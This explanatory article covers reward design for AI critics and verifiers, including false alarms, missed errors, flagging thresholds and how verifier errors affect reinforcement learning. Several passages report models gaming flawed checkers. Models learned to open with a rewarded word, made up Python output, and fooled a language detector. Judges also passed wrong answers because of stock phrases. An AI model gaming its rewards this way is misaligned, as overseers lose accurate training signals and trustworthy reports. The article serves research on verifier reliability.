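# Reward design for AI critics: rewarding accurate verdicts and penalising false alarms

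## What an AI critic does and the two ways it errs

An AI critic is a language model that judges a piece of work, usually another model's, and describes what is wrong with it. Researchers also call such models verifiers, judges or reviewers. A developer can get a critic by prompting a general-purpose model, but many research groups now train one for the job. Training needs a reward, a number that scores each judgment, and developers try to design it to avoid two errors. The critic learns to flag sound work if the reward favours finding faults, and it learns to stay silent about faults if the penalty for false alarms is too large.

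*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained to review code. In one example, a user asks ChatGPT for a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's function tests whether the path starts with `/safedir`. CriticGPT comments that this is insecure. A path in a similarly named directory, such as `/safedir_old`, passes the test, and so can a symbolic link that redirects to a file elsewhere. CriticGPT also recommends a safer check.

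The request and the function are the critic's input. The comment is a *finding*, one specific problem that the critic reports in the work. CriticGPT returned only findings, but many later critics also return a *verdict*, an overall decision that the work is sound or flawed. The right verdict here would be "flawed".

### What critics are for

OpenAI built CriticGPT to help human reviewers. Its contractors spent a median of about fifty minutes reviewing each answer, yet they caught far fewer deliberately inserted bugs than the critic did. When they started from the critic's draft, they wrote more complete reviews than they did alone, with fewer invented bugs than the critic produced alone. They often deleted some of the critic's comments, and this was much of what they contributed.

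Critics also choose among answers. A model that fails a task on one attempt often solves it on another, so a critic that can recognise the good attempt raises the success rate without retraining the model. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that a perfect selector, choosing from all the attempts on the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, would solve 98.9% of the tasks. A critic can also send work back for repair. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a critic called Arbiter for competitive programming and tested it on problems from the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics. With Arbiter's diagnoses, the model GPT-OSS-120B reached an expected 385 points, above the gold-medal threshold, compared with 335 when it had only the contest judge's feedback and the same limit on submissions.

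The remaining use is to supply rewards to another model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs for a prompt, a scoring rule gives each output a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The model never needs to see a correct answer. For some tasks a program can compute the score, for instance by running tests on code. Where no such program exists, a critic can provide the score, but the model then learns from the critic's mistakes too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites an experiment in which single symbols or stock opening phrases alone led Llama-3-70B, acting as judge, to pass wrong answers 80.6% of the time on average. A model in training can find such a trick by chance and repeat it.

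Developers also train the critic itself this way. *SWE-Critix* (2026), which describes a critic for the work of coding agents, uses a simple reward: +1 if the critic's yes-or-no verdict agrees with the test results, and −1 if it does not. This rule penalises both kinds of wrong verdict equally, which is a design choice even if nobody made it deliberately.

### The four outcomes of a verdict

Work is sound or flawed, and the critic flags it or passes it:

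| | Critic flags it | Critic passes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Work is flawed** | caught error | missed error |
| **Work is sound** | false alarm | correct pass |

A single critic can make both errors. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI agent for open mathematical problems, with a critic that checks its proofs. On one problem, the critic passed a proof that human referees later rejected because it relied on a technical claim that the cited references did not prove. On another, the critic rejected the proof at every stage, though the referees judged it correct apart from minor revisions.

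Over many verdicts, four rates describe how a critic behaves and what it faces:

- *Precision* is the share of flags that are right: caught errors divided by all flags.
- *Recall* is the share of flawed work that the critic flags: caught errors divided by all flawed pieces.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound work that the critic flags: false alarms divided by all sound pieces.
- The *base rate* is the share of the work under review that is flawed.

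Precision is the share of a critic's flags that are correct, while the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it wrongly flags. Precision also depends on the base rate of real failures. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), which covers a set of critics in an educational product, warns that when real failures are rare, a false-alarm rate of 1% is enough to swamp them with false alarms.

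The terms "false alarm" and "missed error" are unambiguous, but "false positive" can mean either, depending on which verdict a paper treats as positive. A reader who thinks of a medical test will take "positive" to mean that the critic found a fault, so that a false positive is a false alarm. Many papers instead treat acceptance as positive, which makes a false positive a missed error. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, give correct code the label 1, so the false alarms they study appear in their tables as false negatives. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a positive verdict is agreement with the model under review, so a false positive is an endorsement of a wrong answer. Deng and colleagues test a "false-positive penalty" that penalises the critic for accepting a faulty program, not for raising a false alarm. *Checking the Checkers* lists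 one verifier with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a set of mathematics problems, meaning that it passed about a third of the wrong answers and rejected about a sixth of the right ones. Precision and recall also depend on the choice of positive class. "Accepted-class precision", for example, is the share of passed work that is sound.

### How untrained frontier models err

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, measured both errors in general-purpose models. Their benchmark, TRAVERSE, appeared in September 2026 and consists of recorded runs by AI agents on long tasks. In the software-engineering part, agents try to resolve real GitHub issues. This part has 306 failed runs, in which human annotators marked the first mistake, and 294 correct ones. Each model, acting as judge, reads a whole run and either names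 the first mistaken step or reports that there is none. Naming any step counts as a flag.

Rahman and colleagues report precision and recall, and the counts follow by arithmetic. GPT-5.5 had a recall of 82.0%, so it caught 251 of the 306 failed runs. Its precision was 60.9%, so those 251 made up 60.9% of its flags, which puts the total at 412. The other 161 flags fell on correct runs, and 161 out of 294 is a false-alarm rate of 55%. The same steps give the other rows:

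| Judge | Precision | Recall | Missed errors (of 306) | False alarms (of 294) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.9% | 82.0% | 55 | 161 | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.3% | 70.6% | 90 | 142 | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 65.3% | 62.1% | 116 | 101 | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.0% | 31.7% | 209 | 50 | 17% |

GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged more than half of the correct runs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged one in six, but accepted two thirds of the failed runs. Their false-alarm rates differ by a factor of three, yet their precision differs by only five points. Critics with almost the same accuracy can also make different kinds of errors. GPT-5.5 gave 216 wrong verdicts and Gemini 3.0 Flash gave 217, but three quarters of GPT-5.5's were false alarms, while more than half of Gemini's were missed errors.

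These are weak results in absolute terms too. A critic that flagged every run without reading it would have a precision of 51% and a recall of 100%. Rahman and colleagues combine the two using F1, their harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower value than an ordinary average is. This critic would have an F1 of 67.5%, and only one of the six judges, GPT-5.5, did better (69.9%).

A right verdict can also rest on a wrong finding. GPT-5.5 flagged 251 of the failed runs but named the exact step of the first mistake in 67, or 21.9% of all failed runs.

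Some of the false alarms may be disagreements about what counts as a mistake. The annotators counted a step as a mistake only if it was a decision that was wrong on the evidence available at the time and took the task off every path that could still solve it. A judge with a looser definition will flag more. The human labels are also somewhat noisy, with an agreement of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Neither point accounts for a threefold gap between two judges that read the same runs.

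On TRAVERSE's computer-use runs, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 92% of the failures and raised false alarms on about half of the correct runs, so it is not a lenient judge in general. GPT-5.5 raised false alarms on about 80% of the correct runs, but its precision was still 78.6% because three quarters of all the computer-use runs had failed.

Stronger models than these two now exist. GPT-5.5 came out on April 23, 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026), and Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026 (Epoch AI, *Claude Opus 4.6*). Epoch AI's database now ranks Opus 4.6 37th of 240 models. A newer release alone does not remove the problem. Deng and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 without tools on 1,046 programs with well-hidden bugs, and it wrongly passed about a quarter of them. Training on the task may do more. Rahman and colleagues report that Scout, a small verifier they trained on related data,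 avoids leaning in either direction.

### Where the critic draws the line

A critic can raise more false alarms either because it is worse at telling sound work from flawed work or because it needs less doubt before it flags something. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human observers, measures these separately. *Sensitivity* (written d′) is how different sound and flawed work look to the critic, and the *criterion* is the threshold at which the critic calls work flawed.

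*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to five language models that checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. It kept the recommendations and evidence fixed and varied the account of how the assistant had reached its choice. The judges wrongly rejected 39% of the correct recommendations when given no account and 60% when given a detailed one, and accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Sensitivity did not fall (d′ went from 2.4 to 2.7), so the judges could still tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones but had become more inclined to reject. The planted errors were easy, and the judges caught at least 99% of them throughout, which makes d′ hard to estimate precisely. The result may also not carry over to subtle errors.

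The wording of the request can have a similar effect. Jin and Chen asked GPT-4o, now an old model, whether short Python programs met their specifications. On one benchmark, when they also asked for an explanation, the share of faulty programs it accepted fell from 3.7% to zero, but its false-alarm rate rose from 36% to 74%. When they asked for a repair as well, the false-alarm rate reached 88%.

A critic that sets the right threshold for flagging a problem is usually called *calibrated*, and the term has two senses.

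The first kind of calibration concerns stated confidence. When a calibrated critic gives pieces of work a 70% chance of being flawed, about 70% of them are. Qwen3-Next-80B, one of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, was far from calibrated. Its average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a correct recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one, so nobody could have used its confidence to filter out its false alarms.

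In the second sense, which applies to verdicts given without a probability, a critic is calibrated if it flags work exactly when the probability of a fault exceeds an intended *flagging threshold*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, call the corresponding property in question-answering "behavioral calibration", meaning that the model answers only when its chance of being right is above a stated target, and otherwise says it does not know. An evaluator can check this without asking for probabilities by varying the target and measuring how the rates of right and wrong answers change.

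A critic can have either property without the other. A critic with accurate probabilities will still annoy its users with unwanted flags if it flags anything above 20% when they wanted a threshold of 80%. Accurate probabilities don't prove skill, either. A critic that gave every software-engineering run in TRAVERSE a 51% chance of failure would be perfectly calibrated in the first sense, but useless for telling one run from another. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) criticises standard calibration metrics for a related reason, which is that they mix the ability to discriminate with a general tendency towards confident or cautious answers.

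The second sense also depends on how much harm each kind of error does to the people who act on the verdict, which the critic cannot learn from the work itself. A threshold of 20% suits a reviewer who would rather check four sound programs than miss one bad one, and 80% suits a reviewer with no time to spare.

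## Deciding what false alarms and missed errors cost

The harm done by a critic's mistake depends on how its verdict is used. A false alarm does more harm when the verdict goes to a programmer, who loses a few minutes and may stop reading the critic's comments. A model in training loses the reward for one good answer but has others to learn from. A missed error does more harm in training, because the model is rewarded for its mistake and becomes more likely to repeat it. A programmer is left with a bug that might have been missed without the critic too.

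### When a person reads the verdict

OpenAI trained a code reviewer for Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how it reads proposed code changes, known as pull requests, and comments on the problems it finds. They want the reviewer's comments to maximise this quantity:

P(correct) × saving − verification cost − P(incorrect) × false-alarm cost

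The saving is what the user gains from a correct comment. The verification cost is the effort of checking the comment, which the user pays either way, and the false-alarm cost is the further damage from a wrong one. Silence earns zero, so a comment is worth posting when the total is positive. If P is the probability that the comment is correct, this means:

P > (verification cost + false-alarm cost) / (saving + false-alarm cost)

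The right-hand side is the flagging threshold. Suppose that catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 15. The threshold is then 20/75, or 27%. Other costs give very different thresholds:

| Saving (minutes) | Verification | False alarm | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 15 | 27% |
| 60 | 5 | 60 | 54% |
| 10 | 5 | 15 | 80% |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 118%: never comment |

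If fixing a problem would save 2 minutes, even a comment that is certain to be correct is not worth posting, because checking it takes longer than that. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a personal research notebook.

The formula counts a missed error only as the saving the user did not get, so the saving has to include all the harm the bug would have done. A team that counts debugging time but leaves out a possible security breach will set the threshold too high. The threshold also varies between findings, because some bugs do far more harm than others. A later section explains how to turn thresholds into reward values.

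Trębacz and colleagues put precision first and raised recall only as far as precision allowed. They reasoned that people bypass a slow or noisy tool, which then catches no errors. They accepted a modest loss of recall in exchange for developers' trust. In the formula, lost trust is part of the false-alarm cost, and the second row of the table shows how quickly a larger cost raises the threshold.

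Users can also change the balance between recall and precision, either in the request or in an AGENTS.md file, which holds a project's instructions for coding agents. The instructions tested ranged from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible, and the same model gained recall and lost precision as they became more permissive. GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole repository and run code than when it saw only the proposed change.

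In use at OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself in the cloud, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% on human-written pull requests. The share of comments that lead to a change is only a rough guide to precision, because an author may ignore a real bug or make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer. It is also an average, while the threshold applies to each comment, so a reviewer that is right half the time overall could still post many comments with a 10% chance of being right.

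These figures also don't count missed errors. To estimate recall, Trębacz and colleagues used problems that an earlier review model had found and people had confirmed. The newer reviewer found a large share of the serious ones even with little compute. But this test leaves out bugs the earlier model never found, and it cannot show whether the reviewer's new findings are correct.

### When the verdict trains another model

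For automated checks that score a model in training, Trębacz and colleagues reverse the priority. They want to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if the checks are over-sensitive. Such checks can also use extra information about the task, so they don't have to infer what a programmer intended. They advise against using one critic for both jobs, because a model that learns to score well with it may produce overly cautious or stylised code. They offer this as a lesson from practice and report no experiment that tests it.

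Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive a similar position in *OS-Themis*. Their critic judges agents that operate phones and computers through the screen. It splits a run into milestones, checks each one, looks for failures the check overlooked, and then gives a reward of 1 or 0. They also put precision first, but they mean the precision of passing verdicts, so they want few missed errors, whereas Trębacz and colleagues want few false alarms.

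The derivation starts with an agent that completes a task with probability *p*. The critic passes good runs with probability ρ and bad runs with probability α, so its false-alarm rate is 1 − ρ and its missed-error rate is α. The agent's expected reward is:

*p*ρ + (1 − *p*)α = α + (ρ − α)*p*

Training changes the agent to raise this number. Only *p* depends on the agent, so the expected size of each update is proportional to the margin ρ − α. If a critic passes good and bad runs equally often, the margin is zero and the agent learns nothing from it.

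Making the critic stricter lowers ρ by some amount δ and α by some amount Δ. The margin grows only if Δ is larger than δ. The precision of the passes improves under a weaker condition, ρΔ > αδ, so the two goals can conflict. Suppose half the runs are good, and a critic passes 90% of good runs and 20% of bad ones, while a stricter version passes 80% and 15%. The stricter version raises the share of passes that are right from 82% to 84%, but lowers the margin from 70 points to 65. It therefore gives cleaner rewards but a smaller average update. Li and colleagues favour clean rewards as long as ρ is already high, but warn that if ρ is too low, rewards become so rare that learning is slow and unstable. *Checking the Checkers* lists the choice between precision and margin as an open disagreement in the field.

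Li and colleagues tested OS-Themis on 1,409 runs, about half of them good, with and without the component that looks for overlooked failures. Their precision and recall figures imply that this component cut the missed-error rate from 14.6% to 6.3% and raised the false-alarm rate from 11.6% to 17.7%. Precision and margin both improved, the margin by about two points, so there was no need to choose between them.

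Training with rewards from OS-Themis raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on AndroidWorld, a test of phone tasks, from 47.6% to 54.7%. With rewards from a simpler judge called ZeroGUI, the score reached 51.7%. This doesn't show which error matters more, because OS-Themis made fewer errors of both kinds than ZeroGUI. The result for a third critic, SEAgent, is more informative about strictness. SEAgent passed only 18% of the good Android runs in the benchmark, yet training with it raised the agent's score by 2.4 points.

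### What wrongly passed answers do to the model

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested the two errors separately. They used GRPO, a common training algorithm that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt, and their theory for it contains the same margin. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversed some of the test results that served as rewards. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table gives averages over five runs:

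| Good answers rejected | Wrong answers passed | Margin | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Whether the model improved depended on the sign of the margin. At a margin of 0.3, missed errors did more damage than false alarms, but only by 1.4 points.

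That ranking may hold only for hard problems. GRPO divides each reward difference by the spread of rewards in the group. When most answers are wrong, a strict critic gives few rewards, so the spread is small and each reward counts for more. According to Rad and colleagues' equation, in the two middle cases the model learns faster with the strict critic until about half of the answers are right, and faster with the lenient one after that. The crossover is approximate because the equation ignores the effects of small groups.

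Random errors are also a mild test, because a model cannot learn to cause them. Real critics tend to make the same mistake on the same kind of answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such mistakes into an otherwise perfect checker for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. One version passed any answer that contained a chosen word.

When the checker rewarded the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and still reasoned mostly correctly, but its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, against 85.6% with a perfect checker. When the checker rewarded "python", accuracy collapsed to 0.6% because the model learned to write Python-like code, which it could not run, and make up the output. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the model already shows the rewarded behaviour and whether that behaviour goes with right or wrong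 answers. If it goes with wrong answers, accuracy collapses when the behaviour is already common, but the behaviour tends to die out when it is rare.

The checker's initial error rate did not predict the outcome. In another version, the checker passed answers within a certain distance of the correct one. By about step 50 it was passing nearly everything, so the rewards no longer distinguished good answers from bad and learning stalled. Egashira and colleagues then accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, which halved the range. This checker made fewer errors at the start, but the trained models ended up worse, probably because it pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

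Those errors were artificial, but Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that occur naturally in MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. Zhang registered the analysis plan, then trained one group of models on the original tests and another on a separate set of about 105 tests per problem. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the models trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower than the other group on new problems, with an upper bound of 0.75 on the gap.

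There are two reasons not to generalise from this. Only about half of the programs that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones were really wrong. The models were also small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and were trained for only 400 steps. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training, which suggests that these models never learned to exploit the weak tests, though a stronger model might.

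Model-based critics have produced mixed results. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) had language models predict whether programs would pass their tests and used the predictions as rewards to train Qwen3 8B. The best score during training was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 when the tests were run. Both judges recognised over 90% of the programs that would pass, but more of the smaller judge's "pass" verdicts were wrong. The rewards from the smaller judge kept rising while Qwen3 8B's real performance fell.

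This looks like damage from missed errors, but each judge had only one run. Each judge also graded a different model's output, and a model that gets worse writes more wrong programs for its judge to pass. Plesner and colleagues therefore say their experiments cannot establish whether precision or recall matters more.

Two other papers report that imperfect checking can be enough. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to confirm answers. The share of correct answers that Lean confirmed varied widely between settings, but final accuracy was similar. The paper attributes this to the reliability of the confirmations. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards more generally. It trains models with one set of language-model judges and evaluates them with a more trusted set, and it acknowledges that the two sets may share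 biases.

A developer cannot work out from the reward how much harm false alarms and missed errors do. Suppose a critic at first passes 50% of answers, and 10% of those are wrong. Later it passes 60%, and 30% of those are wrong. The average reward rises, but the share of all answers that are both passed and correct falls from 45% to 42%. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no monitor can detect this decline from the training record alone, even with access to every answer, verdict and model parameter. The record would look the same if all the passed answers were correct.

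The remedy is outside information about whether some of the passed answers are correct. Moya and colleagues get this from audits and adjust training to make the wrong answers less likely. In their language-model test, this reversed the decline in correctness. Egashira and colleagues periodically replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one. Doing this one step in ten was mostly enough to prevent a plateau, but preventing collapse required doing it every second step.

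### When false alarms slow or stop learning

False alarms mostly delayed learning in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a common mathematical format, the models stopped using the format and then learned the arithmetic. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo fooled the language detector by adding repetitive English words. Both improved at the task, though later than usual. The delay is harmless only if the developer can train for longer and doesn't mind the habits the model picks up.

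Ordinary false alarms can also lower the trained model's score. *Checking the Checkers* describes an audit of 226,000 answers rejected by a rule-based mathematics checker, 38.5% of which were correct. Most of these correct answers differed from the reference answer only in language, formatting or notation. When a small model rechecked the rejections, the trained model's score rose from 51.8 to 54.5.

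GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers, so it can learn nothing from a group when the critic rejects every answer. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in eight attempts on average, and GRPO samples eight answers. With a perfect critic, at least one answer earns a reward in 66% of groups. If the critic rejects 70% of correct answers, that falls to 26%. In practice, false alarms may be concentrated on hard problems. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that rejected 49.0% of the correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. If a critic rejects every answer in a subject area, the model learns nothing from training on that area.

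The training method can also change which error is more dangerous. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, start from the fact that many checks are more reliable when they reject an answer than when they pass one. They asked Qwen3-4B to look for errors in its own answers to olympiad problems. Of the answers it flagged, 95.8% were wrong, but so were 46.3% of the answers it passed. It caught only 12.5% of the wrong answers.

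Xu and colleagues' method makes rejected answers less likely and never directly rewards a passed one. It skips groups in which the critic rejected every answer, because rejections alone don't show what a better answer would look like. Across five benchmarks in code, logic and mathematics, Qwen3-4B solved 52.9% of problems within 16 attempts after this training, compared with 48.9% after GRPO and 46.9% before training. Missed errors do less harm under this method because a pass brings no reward. But the method depends on the rejections being right, since each false alarm trains the model away from a good answer.

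## Writing the reward for a single verdict

The simplest reward for a verdict is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Coder*, used this reward to train two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The model reads a programming problem and another model's program, writes a critique, and ends with a verdict of true or false, which is checked against a label. A missing verdict also gets 0. Ruan and colleagues mainly wanted the models to write better code, so only a fifth of the training tasks were critiques and the rest were ordinary coding problems. The smaller model then scored 59.0% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, 2.4 points more than after training on coding problems alone.

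This reward sets the flagging threshold at 0.5. Let *p* be the probability that the work is flawed, given everything the critic has read. A flag earns *p* on average and a pass earns 1 − *p*, so flagging is better when *p* is above 0.5. The rewards of +1 and −1 in SWE-Critix give the same threshold, because a flag earns 2*p* − 1 and a pass earns 1 − 2*p*. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) makes the general point that algorithms designed to maximise accuracy implicitly use a threshold of 0.5.

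Strictly, *p* is the probability that the work is labelled "flawed". Ruan and colleagues labelled a program correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests, because slow tests sometimes timed out and made correct programs look wrong. A critic therefore earns nothing for flagging a real bug that makes a program fail one test in ten.

### Adding a penalty

A developer who wants fewer false alarms can subtract an amount λ whenever the critic flags sound work:

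| | Critic flags it | Critic passes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Work is flawed** | 1 | 0 |
| **Work is sound** | −λ | 1 |

A flag now earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average, and a pass still earns 1 − *p*. Flagging is better when *p* > (1 + λ)(1 − *p*), which gives the threshold:

*p* > (1 + λ) / (2 + λ)

The reward can instead penalise missed errors. If passing flawed work earns −μ and a false alarm earns 0, a flag earns *p* on average and a pass earns (1 − *p*) − μ*p*. Flagging therefore earns more than passing when *p* is above a threshold of 1/(2 + μ).

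| Size of the penalty | Threshold with the penalty on false alarms | Threshold with the penalty on missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% |

The developer usually starts from a target threshold *t* and has to work out the penalty. For targets above one half, the false-alarm penalty is λ = (2*t* − 1)/(1 − *t*). For targets below one half, the missed-error penalty is μ = (1 − 2*t*)/*t*. The code reviewer in the previous section had a threshold of 27% when a caught bug saved an hour, which gives μ = 1.75. When a caught bug saved only ten minutes, the threshold was 80%, which gives λ = 3. High targets need large penalties, with λ = 8 for a target of 90% and λ = 18 for 95%.

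### Only the differences between rewards matter

The threshold depends on how much the critic gains by being right, not on the penalty alone. On sound work, this gain is *A*, the reward for a correct pass minus the reward for a false alarm. On flawed work, it is *B*, the reward for a caught error minus the reward for a missed one. Elkan derives the threshold for any table of costs, and in terms of rewards it is *A*/(*A* + *B*). With a false-alarm penalty of λ, *A* is 1 + λ and *B* is 1.

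*SA-DRL* (Ferdous, Islam and Islam, 2026) trained ransomware detectors with a penalty of 2 for a missed attack and 0.5 for a false alarm. With these penalties, the threshold is 20% if right verdicts earn nothing. If right verdicts earn +1, *A* is 1.5 and *B* is 3, so the threshold is 33%. Anyone copying penalties from a paper therefore needs to copy its rewards for right verdicts too.

Giving unequal rewards for right verdicts can move the threshold for flagging an error without penalising wrong ones. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, tried a reward of 0.8 for a caught error and 0.6 for a correct pass, which puts the threshold at 43%. Swapping the rewards puts it at 57%. A later section describes how the trained critics responded.

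Elkan also shows that multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, does not change the best decisions. Ruan and colleagues multiplied their critique reward by 0.8 in the first phase of training to keep it from dominating the coding reward. This changed the balance between the two tasks but left the threshold at 50%.

If *A* or *B* is zero or negative, the critic no longer has a reason to judge the work. For example, *A* is zero if the critic is rewarded for catching errors, isn't penalised for false alarms, and gets 0 for every pass. Flagging everything is then an optimal policy. Elkan calls the requirement that mistakes be penalised more than right answers a "reasonableness" condition.

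A subtler mistake is to measure different outcomes from different starting points. Elkan recommends measuring every benefit against the situation before the decision. Suppose a bug caught by the code reviewer saves 60 minutes. After counting the time to check the comment, a correct comment saves 55 minutes compared with silence and a wrong one wastes 20, which gives the threshold of 27%. If the developer also penalises the critic 60 minutes for a missed bug, the same hour counts twice, as a gain when the critic catches the bug and as a loss when it doesn't. *B* then rises to 115 and the threshold falls to 15%.

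A missing verdict also needs a reward. Under the reward with λ, it can safely earn 0, because a pass never earns less than 0 on average. If both kinds of error are heavily penalised, 0 can be too high. For example, if a right verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, a critic that thinks a fault is 50% likely expects to lose 1 point whichever verdict it gives. It does better by producing an unreadable answer, unless that also loses at least 1 point.

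### The mix of training data

The rewards fix the threshold for *p*, but *p* depends on how common flawed work is. Suppose a critic trains on data that is half flawed and learns to flag work when *p* reaches 80%, but only 10% of the work it sees in use is flawed. Elkan's formula for a changed base rate is easiest to apply to odds, the probability of a fault divided by the probability of none. At the threshold, the odds in training are 4 to 1. The base-rate odds fall from 1 to 1 in training to 1 to 9 in use, so the true odds at the threshold are 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. Unless the critic adjusts to the new base rate, it will flag some work that is more likely sound than flawed.

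To have an 80% threshold in use, this critic would need a threshold of 36 to 1 odds in training, which requires λ = 35. The calculation assumes that only the proportion of flawed work changes between training and use, not what flawed work looks like. If the bugs are easier to see in training, the formula gives the wrong answer.

The share of correct answers in the training data matters even without a penalty. In Yang and colleagues' training, only about 10% of the sampled answers were correct early on, so a critic that couldn't tell good answers from bad would earn the most reward by rejecting them all. Yang and colleagues tried dividing the reward for each correct verdict by the share of answers, correct or incorrect, that called for that verdict. When 10% of answers were correct, passing a correct answer earned nine times as much as catching an error. By the formula above, this sets the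 threshold equal to the base rate of incorrect answers, here 90%, so the critic gains nothing by favouring the more common verdict. Selecting equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers worked slightly better.

### Rewards that allow silence

Often, a critic that posts comments either flags a problem or stays silent, with no separate "sound" verdict. A natural reward gives 0 for silence, +1 for a true flag and −*b* for a false one. If a flag is true with probability *p*, its expected reward is *p* − *b*(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* > *b*/(1 + *b*).

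This reward is equivalent to the one with λ when *b* = 1 + λ, because the one with λ only adds a point for every piece of sound work, whether or not the critic flags it. But the two penalties are easy to confuse. A penalty of 3 gives a threshold of 75% when silence earns 0, and 80% when a correct pass earns 1.

Kalai and colleagues proposed the silence rule in 2025 for question-answering. Their argument is that most benchmarks give no credit for admitting ignorance, so guessing is always the best policy. They suggest giving each question a *confidence target* *t*, the stated target in their definition of behavioral calibration, and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for mistakes. Solving *t* = *b*/(1 + *b*) for *b* gives the same penalty. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

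Stating the target matters because the best level of caution depends on how heavily mistakes are penalised. A model that isn't told the target can't be best for every possible target unless it is always right, but a model that knows the target can adapt. A developer could train a critic in the same way, by choosing a random threshold for each piece of work, stating it in the prompt and calculating the penalty from it. Users who want different thresholds could then share one critic.

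Current evidence suggests that telling a model the penalty for mistakes is not enough. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 more than 4,000 factual questions, with the scoring rule in the prompt. The rule gave *t* points for "I don't know" and 0 for a mistake, which leads to the same decisions as penalising mistakes. The models abstained more often as *t* rose, but at values equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four were too confident and scored worse than a model that never answers. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

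### When silence becomes a trap

With a penalty of *b* = 4, a critic whose flags are right 70% of the time loses half a point per flag on average (0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5), while flagging nothing loses no points. Ideally, the critic would keep only the flags that are more than 80% likely to be right. But training may suppress all of its flags, and a critic that never flags anything gets no further evidence about which flags are right.

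Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse this collapse for models that answer questions or abstain. In their analysis it requires three conditions:

- answering every question would lose points on average;
- the decision to answer depends on parameters that all questions share, so discouraging bad answers also discourages good ones;
- abstaining is an action that the model chooses during training.

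Removing any one of them prevents the collapse. If the model answers with probability *q*, the training signal for the choice between answering and abstaining is multiplied by *q*(1 − *q*). This factor falls from 0.25 at *q* = 50% to about 0.01 at *q* = 1%, making the signal about 25 times weaker. Developers often add a KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's pull back towards that behaviour is multiplied by the same factor, so it weakens along with the reward signal.

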